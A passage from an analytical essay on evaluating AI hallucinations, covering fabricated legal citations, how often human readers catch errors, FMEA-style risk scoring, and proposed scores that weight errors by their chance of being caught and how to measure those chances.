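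One filing often contains several types of error. Charlotin lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misdescribed cases for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous. For *Coomer v. Lindell*, from 2025, Charlotin lists four invented cases, two false quotations and five misdescribed cases.

### Are misdescribed cases caught less often than invented ones?

We can't answer this question from the 91% figure. Suppose 1,000 filings contain an invented case and another 1,000 contain a misdescribed case but no invented one. If courts catch half of the first group and 5% of the second, they will record 500 and 50 filings, and 91% of the recorded filings will involve an invented case. The record would be the same if the second group had only 100 filings and courts caught half of each group. But courts would miss 950 of the filings with only a misdescribed case in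 the first situation and 50 in the second.

There are reasons to suspect that the truth is nearer the first situation. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists, but noticing that a real case has been misdescribed takes reading and some judgement. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) separates plain fakes from "trickier" inaccuracies. An invented case can also lead a judge to examine the rest of the filing, which may be how the seven misdescribed cases in *Mata* came to light. A brief without fakes might not have received that scrutiny.

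A Pennsylvania lawsuit shows that even an opponent can leave errors unmentioned. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in a motion where the lawyers had misquoted an authority, cited one that did not support their point, or relied on one from an irrelevant jurisdiction. The other side's reply, in November 2025, flagged only one nonexistent quotation. Perhaps the opposing lawyers missed the rest, or perhaps they thought one example was enough, since their goal was to win the case rather than list every error.

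Misdescriptions are also harder for software to detect. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and asked AI models with search tools to find them. Four of the five models found over 80% of the invented cases and of the citations that paired one case's name with another's reference. The weaker models found only about half of the misquotations and misdescriptions. GPT-5 found 95% of the misquotations and 83% of the misdescriptions, but only about 41% of all the passages it flagged contained a planted error. A court using it would have to check many false alarms.

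Part of the gap in the database may come from how judges describe the errors they catch. Lawyers were stretching the meaning of real cases long before chatbots, so a judge who finds a misdescription may treat it as an ordinary bad argument and never mention AI, whereas an invented case is much harder to explain without AI. A decision that doesn't mention AI would not appear in Charlotin's list, even though somebody caught the error.

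Invented cases may be getting harder to spot too. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases, and for each of these models, the median case had more than 500 citations from other courts. For one GPT-4o model, the median was 105. Lawyers are less likely to know obscure cases from memory, so an unfamiliar name is no longer much of a sign that a case is invented. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

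### How well people catch ordinary human errors

False quotations and misdescribed sources got into print long before language models. In March 2009 Shane Fitzgerald, a student in Dublin, added an invented quote to the Wikipedia article on the composer Maurice Jarre, within hours of Jarre's death. Wikipedia's volunteers removed it because it had no source, but obituary writers had already copied it, and newspapers in several countries, including the *Guardian*, printed it. Many thousands of people must have read the quote, but Jarre was not alive to deny it, and nobody exposed it until Fitzgerald wrote to the newspapers himself about a month later.

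In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier measured how often newspapers make ordinary mistakes by surveying people whom 14 American newspapers had used as sources. They reported errors in 61% of local news and feature stories, though they could have been wrong themselves or objecting to emphasis rather than fact. Maier's *Setting the Record Straight* (2007) found that ten newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the articles that sources had identified as factually wrong, so anyone who judged a newspaper's accuracy by its corrections would miss nearly all of its mistakes.

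Researchers also misdescribe one another's work. Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical papers with the sources they cited. The cited source did not properly support the statement in 16.9% of cases, and about half of those errors were major. These errors are similar to a lawyer citing a real case for a point it doesn't support. Peer reviewers had let them through, and most readers of a medical paper don't open its references.

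Plausible errors in published writing went unchecked long before chatbots, so an evaluator who compares models with people should not assume that the human text is free of them. Errors from models may still be worse, since a chatbot can produce a well-phrased quote in a second for anybody who wants one.

### Who finds the errors

Ordinary readers seem to have found few of these errors by noticing that the text looked wrong. The people who found them mostly had first-hand knowledge, like the EFF's staff, or something to gain, like opposing lawyers and a company that sells detection software. Reporters like Mullin and van den Bos had no first-hand knowledge of the quotes, but exposing a false quote made a good story, and they could ask the people who would know.

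A large readership is therefore a weak safeguard. Suppose that 5,000 people read Ruth Tarrowby's biography, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of discovering that she never spoke the sentence in quotation marks. The probability that at least one of them discovers it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^5,000 ≈ 5%

If Tarrowby also reads the biography and has a 50% chance of noticing, the probability rises to about 52%, so she adds far more than the other 5,000 readers combined. She might still decide a harmless remark isn't worth a letter or, like McIntyre, be unsure whether she said something similar.

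This pattern partly supports the view that the worst errors get caught. Lawyers check the citations that could lose them a case, and people complain about quotes that make them look bad. But the victim or an opponent has to see the text first. A patient given the wrong methotrexate dose may never see the text it came from, and nobody reads a private chatbot answer except the person who asked for it.

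### Why known cases can't show how many remain

Somebody caught every error described here. The UNC librarian who reviewed the court cases found it "somewhat chilling" that they include only people who were caught and whom a court reported. Before an error enters a list like Charlotin's, somebody must notice it and raise it, a judge must discuss it in a decision, and the compiler must find that decision. Somebody can also notice an error without raising it, as Vandermeersch did when he noticed false quotes in his newsletter and left them in place.

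Even lists of the same kind of case differ. According to UNC Law Library, at the start of June 2026 Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases, while the legal database Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797. Their criteria aren't identical, so the differences don't show how many cases each one missed.

The lists can't show who makes the most mistakes, either. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee classified 64% of 100 British entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers or their teams. He warns that these figures don't show how the groups' error rates compare. People without lawyers may use chatbots more or check them less, or opposing lawyers may examine their filings more closely. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know the total number of AI-assisted filings and how many contained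 errors that nobody challenged. Audits such as the BBC's test of news assistants avoid this problem by checking every quotation in a sample, whether or not anyone has complained.

The speed of discovery is misleading for the same reason. A list compiled in 2026 can't include an error from that year that takes ten years to find, so the five days for Rosenbaum's book and the Delaware brief don't show that false quotes are usually found quickly. When Liu and colleagues ran their software on briefs from 2012 to 2021, it also found more than ten citation errors that the researchers had not planted. The lawyers who wrote the briefs had made these errors and filed them without noticing.

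## How could a score weight errors by their chance of being caught?

An evaluator who has checked every claim in a sample of answers still has to decide how much each error should count. One way to take account of detectability is to estimate what each error costs on average, allowing for the chance that the reader catches it:

expected cost = sum over errors of [harm if uncaught × (1 − detectability) + cost of catching it × detectability]

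"Harm if uncaught" is severity expressed as an amount, such as pounds or hours lost. The burden of catching an error is mainly the time a reader who notices it spends finding the right detail and correcting the text.

Suppose two models answer the same prompts. Model A makes ten errors, and readers catch each one with probability 0.9. Model B makes six, and readers catch each with probability 0.2. Every uncaught error does one unit of harm. B does better on a plain error count, but on average readers miss 10 × 0.1 = 1 of A's errors and 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 of B's, so B does nearly five times as much harm.

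Charging for caught errors narrows the gap, because readers catch nine of A's errors and only 1.2 of B's.

| Cost of catching one error | Total for model A | Total for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5.04 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.52 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |

If c is how bad it is to fix an error, relative to being misled by one, the two models' totals are equal when 1 + 9c = 4.8 + 1.2c, so c is about 0.49. Model A is therefore better for readers as long as fixing an error is less than about half as bad as being misled by one. That is easily true of the gardening prize in Ruth Tarrowby's biography, which takes seconds to delete. It may not be true for a programmer who loses an afternoon to code that visibly fails, if the hidden fault in the other model's code would only have put a button in the wrong place.

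In the last row, a caught error counts as much as a missed one, so the totals are the same as a plain count. A plain count also ranks models correctly if all errors are equally harmful, equally easy to catch and equally hard to fix. An evaluator who publishes only a count therefore still relies on assumptions like these about detectability for the ranking to be right.

A score should count checking time against an error only if the error caused the checking. A lawyer who looks up every citation spends the same time on either model's brief, so counting that time against the errors the lawyer finds would penalise model A unfairly. But if a visible error makes a reader check ten true statements that they would otherwise have trusted, the time spent on those checks is part of the harm the error does.

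### An engineering precedent

Engineers have long combined severity, frequency and detectability in a single number. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ratings to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, then work first on the failures with the highest numbers.

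The multiplication can give very different failures the same priority. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with one rated 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240. The factory will catch most cases of the first failure, but those that escape can kill a customer. Most cases of the second will escape, but they can cause only minor annoyance.

In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), the statistician Donald Wheeler explains the problem with multiplying the ratings. They are *ordinal*, which means they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A failure rated 8 is worse than one rated 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of two ratings has no clear meaning. Wheeler calls the product of three "nonsense squared". In older car-industry manuals, an occurrence rating of 1 meant at most one failure in 1.5 million,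 and a rating of 10 meant a failure at least half the time. A tenfold increase in the rating therefore represented at least a 750,000-fold increase in probability.

Multiplying the ratings also means that the same small change can affect the result by very different amounts, a flaw listed in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality*. Raising the detection rating from 9 to 10 adds one point for a failure rated 1 on the other two scales, but 100 points for a failure rated 10 on both.

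The proposed score avoids these problems if its inputs are real quantities. OpenRegulatory (2025), which covers medical device regulation, advises never multiplying "probability numbers which are not between 0 and 1". Detectability is a probability, and multiplying a probability by an amount of harm gives an expected harm. A reader commenting on Wheeler's column suggested much the same fix for factories, multiplying the cost of a failure in dollars by its probability and by the probability of not detecting it, but added that exact figures are far easier to get in theory than in practice.

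The problems return if evaluators treat a 1-to-5 rating as the amount of harm. Suppose one model makes a single fatal error, rated 5, and another makes six trivial errors, each rated 1. If nobody catches any of them, the totals are 5 and 6, and the model with the fatal error looks safer.

The car industry eventually stopped multiplying the three ratings to get a risk priority number. The Automotive Industry Action Group, an American trade body, had already suggested in its manual (AIAG, 2008) that engineers should not use this number as their main measure of risk. In June 2019 AIAG (2019) announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA. *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (VDA QMC, 2023), from the VDA's quality centre, describes the change. Engineers still make the three ratings, but look up the combination in a table that gives an *action priority* of high, medium or low. Severity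 has the most influence on the result, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard, introduced the same method.

Quality Digest illustrates the table with a drill that puts holes in the wrong place when a worker misaligns the part. With ratings of 7 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection, the priority is high. Adding a sensor that stops the drill whenever the part is misaligned improves the detection rating to 2, and the factory then makes almost no bad parts. The priority stays high because workers still misalign parts. It falls to low only when the factory also adds a device that pushes the part into position.

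The action priority table is a weak reason to leave detectability out of AI evaluations, even though engineers with long experience of using detectability made it the least important of their three ratings. Someone could add that the handbook never rates human inspection better than 6 on the detection scale, where lower is better, and that a chatbot's reader is a human inspector with no training and little time. But factories use the table to decide what to work on next, and it puts preventing faults ahead of catching them. The drill kept its high priority after the harm had almost disappeared, so the table would be a poor way to compare the damage that two products do.

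Wheeler's own alternative also puts severity first. Engineers rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5, write the ratings in that order as a three-digit code, and work down from the highest code. This avoids multiplication, but a failure coded 511 comes before one coded 455, so a rare and easily caught fatal error would outrank a common, undetectable one that was only slightly less severe.

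Engineers' scales may also be too coarse to distinguish between chatbot errors that people often miss. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to medical AI and bases the detection rating on the probability that a failure goes undetected, with the best rating for probabilities below 0.0001 and the worst for those above 0.2. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study accepted more than a fifth of even the major fabrications, so major and minor fabrications would both get the worst rating.

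### What existing scores weight

Several researchers have proposed scores that give some AI errors more weight than others. The scores described here weight errors by some form of severity, and none has a separate term for the chance that a reader catches the error.

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to each of 21 open-weight models. Other models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. Correct answers score 0, imprecise answers that keep the gist score 0.5 or 1, moderate factual errors 1.5 or 2, errors that would "mislead a typical reader" 2.5 or 3, and confident fabrications 3.5 or 4.

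Wang does not add up these scores. He borrows a formula that seismologists use to compare the numbers of small and large earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

where N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a depends on the total number of errors, and b describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. If b is 1, errors of at least severity 3 are a tenth as common as errors of at least severity 2. A smaller b means that a larger share of the errors are severe.

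DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers 58.6% of the time, but their values of b were 0.655 and 1.122. If the formula held across the whole scale, each extra point of severity would cut the number of errors at least that severe by a factor of 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral. Out of 1,000 errors of at least severity 1, DeepSeek would make about 49 of at least severity 3 and Ministral about 6.

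That illustration probably exaggerates the difference. For each model, Wang separately chose the severity at which to start fitting b. In his full table, which uses the model judges' scores, the fit for DeepSeek starts at 0.5 and the fit for Ministral at 2.5, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale. The general finding is better supported. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different values of b on human-based scores, and 31 did on the model judges' scores. When Wang used the same starting point for every model, between 2 and 38 pairs still differed, depending on the starting point.

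Errorquake reserves the top of its severity scale for fabrication, so the scale does not measure harm. Read literally, it gives the gardening prize a 3.5 or 4 as a confident fabrication, while the wrong methotrexate dose could score 3 or less as an error that misleads a typical reader. Wang reports that 39% of the high-severity errors and none of the low-severity ones were fabrications, but this is partly a result of how the scale is defined.

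The *Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score*, which Doshi (2026) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, applies to medical answers. A program searches each answer for phrases that could lead to harm if a patient acted on them, such as instructions to stop a drug, doses, or advice to go to hospital. Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand. For an answer x,

score(x) = sum of the weights of the phrases found ÷ (1 + log(1 + number of tokens in x))

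The division stops long answers from scoring highly just because they are long. A 50-token answer containing phrases with weights of 1 and 2 scores 3 ÷ (1 + ln 51), or about 0.61.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. "Take 10 mg of methotrexate a week" and "take 10 mg of methotrexate a day" would probably get the same score, because both contain a drug and a dose. In one of Doshi's test prompts, a patient reports hours of chest tightness and shortness of breath. A model that sensibly told this patient to go to the emergency room would score as riskier than one that said nothing useful. Doshi says clearly that the score measures risky language, not medical correctness, so despite its name it can't show how much harm a model's hallucinations do.

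Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, attach the weight to the question. Their benchmark, UniHall, has 2,170 questions about images, each with a risk rating r from 1 to 5. If M is the hallucination score of the answer to a question, the overall score is

sum of (r × M) ÷ sum of r

A mistake on a question rated 5 therefore counts five times as much as the same mistake on a question rated 1. A wrong dose and a misspelt journal name in answers to the same medical question would get the same risk weight, although M could still differ. The ratings are ordinal, so Wheeler's objection to arithmetic on ratings applies here too.

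In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, experts rate possible actions for each case from 1 (severely harmful to recommend) to 9 (severely harmful to omit). A model's score is an F1 that gives more weight to more serious actions. Precision is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. Of these scores, this one comes closest to measuring harm, and it also covers omissions, which a list of false statements leaves out.

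Researchers don't agree on what severity is. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a 1-to-5 severity score for answers about images, based on how firmly the model commits to a false claim. The judge never sees the image. By that standard, a wrong graduation year stated confidently is more severe than a wrong dose stated hesitantly.

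Model judges can also disagree with people about which errors are worse. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people scored colour errors and age errors about 20 points apart, while GPT-4o scored them about two points apart. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a developer who lets a model set the weights should still compare them with human judgements.

Practitioners have suggested including detectability in error weights, but they haven't built a benchmark around it. *Your Severity Weights Are Made Up and That's the Problem* (praveenmyakala) lists it as one of four things that should determine a weight, along with downstream cost, reversibility and frequency. *How Consequence Scoring Works* (saiprapul) offers a worksheet for rating each way an AI system can fail by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. This is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)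 with five-point scales.

### Trivial errors and severe ones

Many errors that nobody catches do little harm. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained a hallucination, but only 13.0% contained one that the researchers thought could change a patient's treatment. Most of the other hallucinations involved references they could not verify. If these results are typical, a score that emphasises unnoticed errors could reward developers for correcting details that don't matter.

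The proportion of serious errors varies widely between tasks. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by a language model. Only 1.47% of the sentences contained hallucinations, but 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Allaf and Ozcan's questions were also unusual, since 45 of the 100 mentioned something invented, such as a nonexistent dental bracket system.

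Trivial errors are a problem only if the score sets every harm to 1, as in the simplified example of models A and B. In the full formula, a hundred wrong years that each do 0.01 units of harm add up to the same harm as one error that does 1 unit. Weighting errors by harm can also reverse a ranking. If we ignore the effort of catching errors, model B's 4.8 uncaught errors do less damage than model A's one if each is less than about 21% as harmful as model A's (1 ÷ 4.8).

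Harmful errors could easily be caught more often than harmless ones, because people say they check more carefully when the topic matters. Multiplying the average harm by the average chance of going unnoticed would then make the total too high. An evaluator has to multiply each error's harm by its own chance of going unnoticed and then add up the results.

A stronger objection is that severity already captures most of what matters. The table applies the formula to Tarrowby's biography, with invented figures for harm and detectability and a burden of 0.2 for catching an error.

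| Error | Harm if uncaught | Chance that a stranger catches it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 1 | 5% | 0.96 |
| Gardening prize | 5 | 95% | 0.44 |
| Invented quote | 5 | 2% | 4.90 |
| Methotrexate dose | 1,000 | 5% | 950 |

The dose error accounts for over 99% of the total expected harm. Even if the reader were a pharmacist with a 95% chance of catching it, its expected harm would be about 50, eight times that of the other three errors together. The harm from different errors can vary by factors of thousands, while the chance of missing them often varies by a factor of about 20. When a few errors are far more dangerous than the rest, a score based on severity alone will usually give about the same ranking as one that also accounts for the chance of being caught.

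Detectability matters more when errors are similarly severe. The prize and the quote have the same harm in the table, but the quote's expected harm is 11 times higher. Detectability can also matter for the most dangerous errors. A dose of 10 grams of methotrexate a day would be even deadlier than 10 milligrams a day, but a patient would have to swallow a thousand 10 mg tablets, so almost nobody would take it. A score based only on severity would rank the 10-gram error as worse, although the 10-milligram error is more likely to kill somebody.

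Severity ratings may also partly reflect how likely an error is to be caught. Judges applying Errorquake's description of an error that would "mislead a typical reader" have to consider whether the reader would believe it. A doctor rating the danger of a wrong dose may likewise assume that a pharmacist will probably stop it. Multiplying such a rating by the chance that nobody catches the error would count the same safeguard twice. To prevent this, evaluators can tell raters to assume that the reader believes the error and acts on it.

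### Different readers and connected errors

An error's chance of being caught depends on what the reader knows. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that the students in their survey rarely mentioned flawed reasoning because it takes expertise to spot.

Averaging over readers helps only if the evaluator does it in the right order. Suppose half of the people who see a wrong dose are patients, who would suffer 100 units of harm and have a 10% chance of catching it. The other half are students writing an essay, who would suffer 10 units and have a 90% chance. The average uncaught harm per reader is

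0.5 × 100 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 10 × 0.1 = 45.5

An evaluator who averaged across users before multiplying would multiply a harm of 55 by a 50% chance of missing the error and get 27.5. That is 40% too low, because the people in most danger are also the least likely to notice the error. Evaluators could instead publish separate scores for experts and ordinary users, so that a hospital could look at the score for its own staff.

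Errors in the same answer also affect one another's chance of being caught. If a reader notices the gardening prize, they may check the rest of the biography, as Loftus's experiment with the brown wallet suggests. A score can still add up the chances of missing each error, because the sum is the average number of missed errors whether or not the errors are independent. But evaluators have to measure each chance with readers who saw the whole answer. If they test the wrong dose in a separate sentence, they will underestimate how often people catch it just after reading about the prize.

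A sum of averages doesn't show how misses cluster. If an answer contains two errors, each with a detectability of 0.5, the reader misses one of them on average. If the reader catches each error independently, they miss both a quarter of the time. If noticing either one always leads to the other, they miss both half the time and otherwise miss neither. The second pattern is more dangerous when two mistakes together do more than twice the harm of one, as when a wrong dose comes with wrong advice about overdose symptoms.

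People who notice one problem often miss others. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to label 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Something went wrong in 62,557 of them. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of these, visibly reacted in 12%, and caught some problems but missed others in the remaining 9%. So users reacted to at least one problem in 13,189 conversations, and in 42% of those they let another pass.

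These failures include misunderstood requests as well as false statements, so the 42% doesn't measure factual errors alone. Some users may also have noticed a mistake and left without reacting, since in 63% of all the conversations the user wrote only one message. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures without any reaction fell to 50%. Newer models failed less often when given 2,000 of the same requests, but most of their failures were still of the kind that users don't react to.

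### Making errors easier to see

A developer could improve its model's score by making the model's errors easier to notice, without reducing their number. If model B's six errors had a detectability of 0.9 instead of 0.2, its total at a catching cost of 0.2 would fall from 5.04 to 1.68, which would beat model A.

When a model hedges its guesses or marks a quotation as untraced, readers benefit as long as the marked statements are more likely to be false than the unmarked ones. If the model adds "probably" to every sentence, readers can't use the word to decide which sentences to check. A score that gave credit for the word would still reward this, while a score based on the errors readers catch would reward it only if they caught more.

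A developer could also exploit the protective effect of absurd errors. Take again the reader who catches 10% of plausible errors normally but 40% after spotting an absurd prize, and give each of three plausible errors a harm of 1. With a catching cost of 0.2 and no prize, the expected cost is 3 × (0.9 + 0.02) = 2.76. If the model inserts a prize after the first error, the expected cost becomes

0.92 + 2 × (0.6 + 0.08) + 0.2 = 2.48

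where the final 0.2 is the cost of dealing with the prize. According to the formula, adding a deliberate falsehood has improved the biography.

A reader who distrusts the page will also look up correct details, which the calculation leaves out. Six of these unnecessary checks, at 0.05 each, would add 0.30 to the total penalty, slightly more than the 0.28 that the trick removed. Evaluators would therefore have to count the unnecessary checks each error causes as part of its penalty. They could also penalise deliberate falsehoods separately, whatever the effect on the total.

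Developers can game severity scores too. Wang warns that they could use Errorquake to look better without reducing real harm, or to keep a low error rate while their remaining errors become rarer and more severe. Wang asks people to use it for diagnosis rather than as a leaderboard target. The same advice applies to a score based on detectability, because it depends on estimates that developers have an interest in choosing in their own favor.

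### Separate rates instead of one total

Evaluators could avoid choosing weights by publishing a separate rate for each kind of error. For example, in Allaf and Ozcan's results, the share of answers with any hallucination ranged from 73% to 100% across five models. For hallucinations that could change treatment, the range was only 10% to 16%, and no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. A dentist who chose the model with the lowest overall rate would mainly have gotten better references.

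Zhou and colleagues publish separate rates alongside their weighted score. Two Qwen models hallucinated at almost the same average rate on questions about knowledge, 27.2% for the older model and 27.3% for the newer. But the older model hallucinated on 38.5% of the questions about references and 26% of those about details, compared with 19.5% and 44% for the newer one. Someone who always looks up references but seldom checks details should prefer the older model, but they couldn't learn this from the averages.

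An error's type is only a rough guide to how easily it is caught, since some invented references are easy to spot and others aren't. Evaluators could instead sort errors by whether ordinary readers catch them. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) makes a similar case for automatic detectors. They were worse at finding errors that a model repeated consistently than errors that changed between attempts, and an overall detection score hid this difference.

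Separate rates need larger samples. Allaf and Ozcan found 65 answers with clinically important hallucinations, an average of 13 per model, too few to distinguish 10% from 16%. The models also tended to produce serious hallucinations on the same questions, so five models gave less independent evidence than the number of answers suggests. Splitting the 65 again by detectability would leave some groups with two or three cases per model.

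Evaluators also can't rank two models from a list of error rates unless one is better on every kind of error. Model A makes more errors that readers catch and model B makes more that they miss, so a buyer has to decide how much worse a missed error is. Evaluators can make that decision easier by publishing the point at which the ranking reverses. For these two models, it reverses when fixing a caught error is 0.49 times as bad as being misled by a missed one, so the buyer only needs a rough idea of whether fixing a typical error is more or less than half as bad as being misled by it.

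## How could the chance that an error is caught be measured?

A score that weights errors by detectability needs measured catch rates, and the rates used so far for Ruth Tarrowby's biography, such as 5% for the wrong graduation year, are guesses. To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know about the errors readers missed as well as the ones they caught. Researchers can plant the errors themselves or check every claim in a set of real answers.

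### Planting errors

Planting errors is an old technique in software testing. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in 1972 that one member of a team should insert known faults into a program for the others to find. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, gives the formula. If the testers find s of the S planted faults and n real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

N = S × n ÷ s

Suppose they find 70 of 100 planted faults and 140 real ones. The program then had about 200 real faults, of which 60 remain.

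Mills wanted to estimate N, the number of errors already in a program before any were planted. For a chatbot's errors, the useful figure is s ÷ S, the share of planted errors that readers catch. Researchers can calculate it separately for plausible and salient errors.

The researchers start with answers they have checked in full and change one detail in each. They then remove anything else in the answer that would give the change away, so that a reader can't find the error just by noticing an inconsistency. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of research papers, includes errors of that kind. In one, a speed-up of 2.25 times is changed to 2.5 in the abstract but left at 2.25 in the results. A careful reader could catch that by comparing the two sections, but couldn't catch the 1994 in Tarrowby's biography this way, because nothing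 else there contradicts it.

To compare plausible errors with salient ones fairly, researchers need pairs that do the same harm, such as two errors that lead to the same wrong decision. Suppose a conference gives a longer slot to speakers who graduated before 1995. Tarrowby graduated in 1996, so an organiser who believes either "1994" or "1894" will give her the wrong slot. Any difference in how often organisers do so is then due to how easily they notice each error.

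An experiment should give readers a real task without hinting that they should look for mistakes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. Their 77 participants, recruited from two universities, had the task on one half of the screen and a chatbot and search engine on the other. The researchers chose the three tasks so that participants would have to judge the planted misinformation by common sense, by comparison with a supplied text, or by searching online. A browser extension logged clicks, copying, pasting and switches to other windows, and the main outcome was how much the misinformation affected the final answers.

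A reader's final answer may not show whether they caught an error. Someone writing a programme may leave out a false date to save space, or may check the date, find the same mistake elsewhere and keep it. Blanchard and colleagues found that researchers usually measure reliance and infer scepticism from it. A better study would require readers to use the detail and would separately record whether they opened a source, questioned the chatbot or changed the text. It would also need a comparison group that receives answers without errors. If 3% of that group change a correct date and 5% of the other readers change a wrong one, the difference is weak evidence that those readers noticed the error.

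Researchers shouldn't tell readers, human or model, how many errors to expect, because readers can then report the right number without finding more of the errors. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99 when the prompt gave the number, while its score for describing the actual errors stayed at 0.20.

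### How many readers and how many errors

If d is the expected detectability and m is the margin of error the researchers will accept, the number of readers they need for a 95% confidence interval is roughly

n = 1.96² × d × (1 − d) ÷ m²

Evaluators need about 457 readers, each of whom sees one error, to measure a catch rate of about 5% to within two percentage points. With 100 readers, they would expect five catches, and that result would mean the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If none of 60 readers catches an error, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

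If all 457 people read the same wrong year, the study would give a precise catch rate for that error, but not for plausible errors in general. To account for this, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* treats all the results for one planted error as a cluster, which gave 145 clusters. If k readers see each error and their results have a correlation of r, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1) × r. With ten readers per error and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the study needs about 870 readers instead of 457, and 87 different errors.

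It is better to give each reader several answers with one error planted among them than to give each reader twenty errors. The second design would require fewer readers, but a reader who catches one error may start hunting for others, as Loftus's brown wallet experiment suggests. Errors are also less frequent in normal use.

### Telling readers afterwards

The method depends on deceiving people, so researchers need an ethics committee's approval and have to debrief everyone. They should start the debriefing with an open question, such as whether anything in the answer seemed odd, because some readers will have had doubts and done nothing about them. Then they should name the false detail and give the correct one, because specific warnings work better than a general statement that some answers contained errors. Readers should be able to withdraw their data. Nothing they write should leave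 the study, and researchers shouldn't plant an error such as a wrong methotrexate dose in a document that could reach a patient.

### Are planted errors like natural ones?

The most serious objection to planting errors, almost as old as the method, is that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, cite John Musa, a specialist in software reliability, as making this argument about software faults. Pfleeger explains that the problem is hard to fix because testers don't know what a program's typical faults are until they have found them. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, make a similar complaint about benchmarks whose creators told a model to hallucinate. The violet Sun in Nahar and colleagues'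 experiment has the same problem.

Pfleeger suggests basing planted faults on records from similar projects. For chatbots, researchers could similarly ask current models thousands of questions with known answers and plant the wrong answers they give. The researchers would still control where each error appears, but a model would have made it naturally. This removes much of the problem, although errors that the researchers' answer key misses would still be left out.

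### Auditing a random sample

Researchers with access to real conversations can estimate detectability without planting errors. They draw a random sample, check every claim in it, and read what each user did next. If the checkers find 400 errors and users questioned 20 of them, the estimate is 5%.

The sample has to be random so that it includes errors nobody questioned. Users caught every error they flagged, so a sample of only flagged errors would give an estimate of 100% whatever the true rate. The chance of selection can vary between conversations. For example, researchers could take one in ten conversations about medicine and one in a thousand about other subjects, then weight the results to correct for the difference. But the chance of selection must not depend on whether the user complained.

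The 400 conversations that Ren and colleagues checked by hand are the closest template, but they are not a simple random sample. The team started with a million conversations from 2023 and kept only English ones with exactly two exchanges. They also removed any with redacted text such as personal names, which probably excluded many requests for biographies. Dropping groups of conversations that were mainly about stories or code left about 25,600. They sorted these into 24 clusters by topic and took the conversations closest to the centre of each, which favours typical requests over unusual ones.

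Full checking also proved difficult. When three trained annotators independently judged the same 200 conversations, they agreed only moderately on whether each answer contained a hallucination (a *kappa* of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

Finding errors takes even more work with current models because their errors are rarer. At the 0.8% rate of false claims reported for GPT-5.2, checkers would have to examine about 57,000 claims to find 457 errors. At five minutes per claim, that would take nearly 4,800 hours. A model could do most of the checking, but it would miss some of the plausible errors that the audit is meant to find.

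Logs also miss errors that users catch without telling the chatbot. A user who spots the wrong year may just correct it in the programme, so the share of errors that users question in the chat is lower than the share they catch. Researchers could contact a random subset of users the next day and ask to see what they did with the answer. Asking whether the answer was accurate might itself prompt a check.

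### Estimating missed errors from two readers

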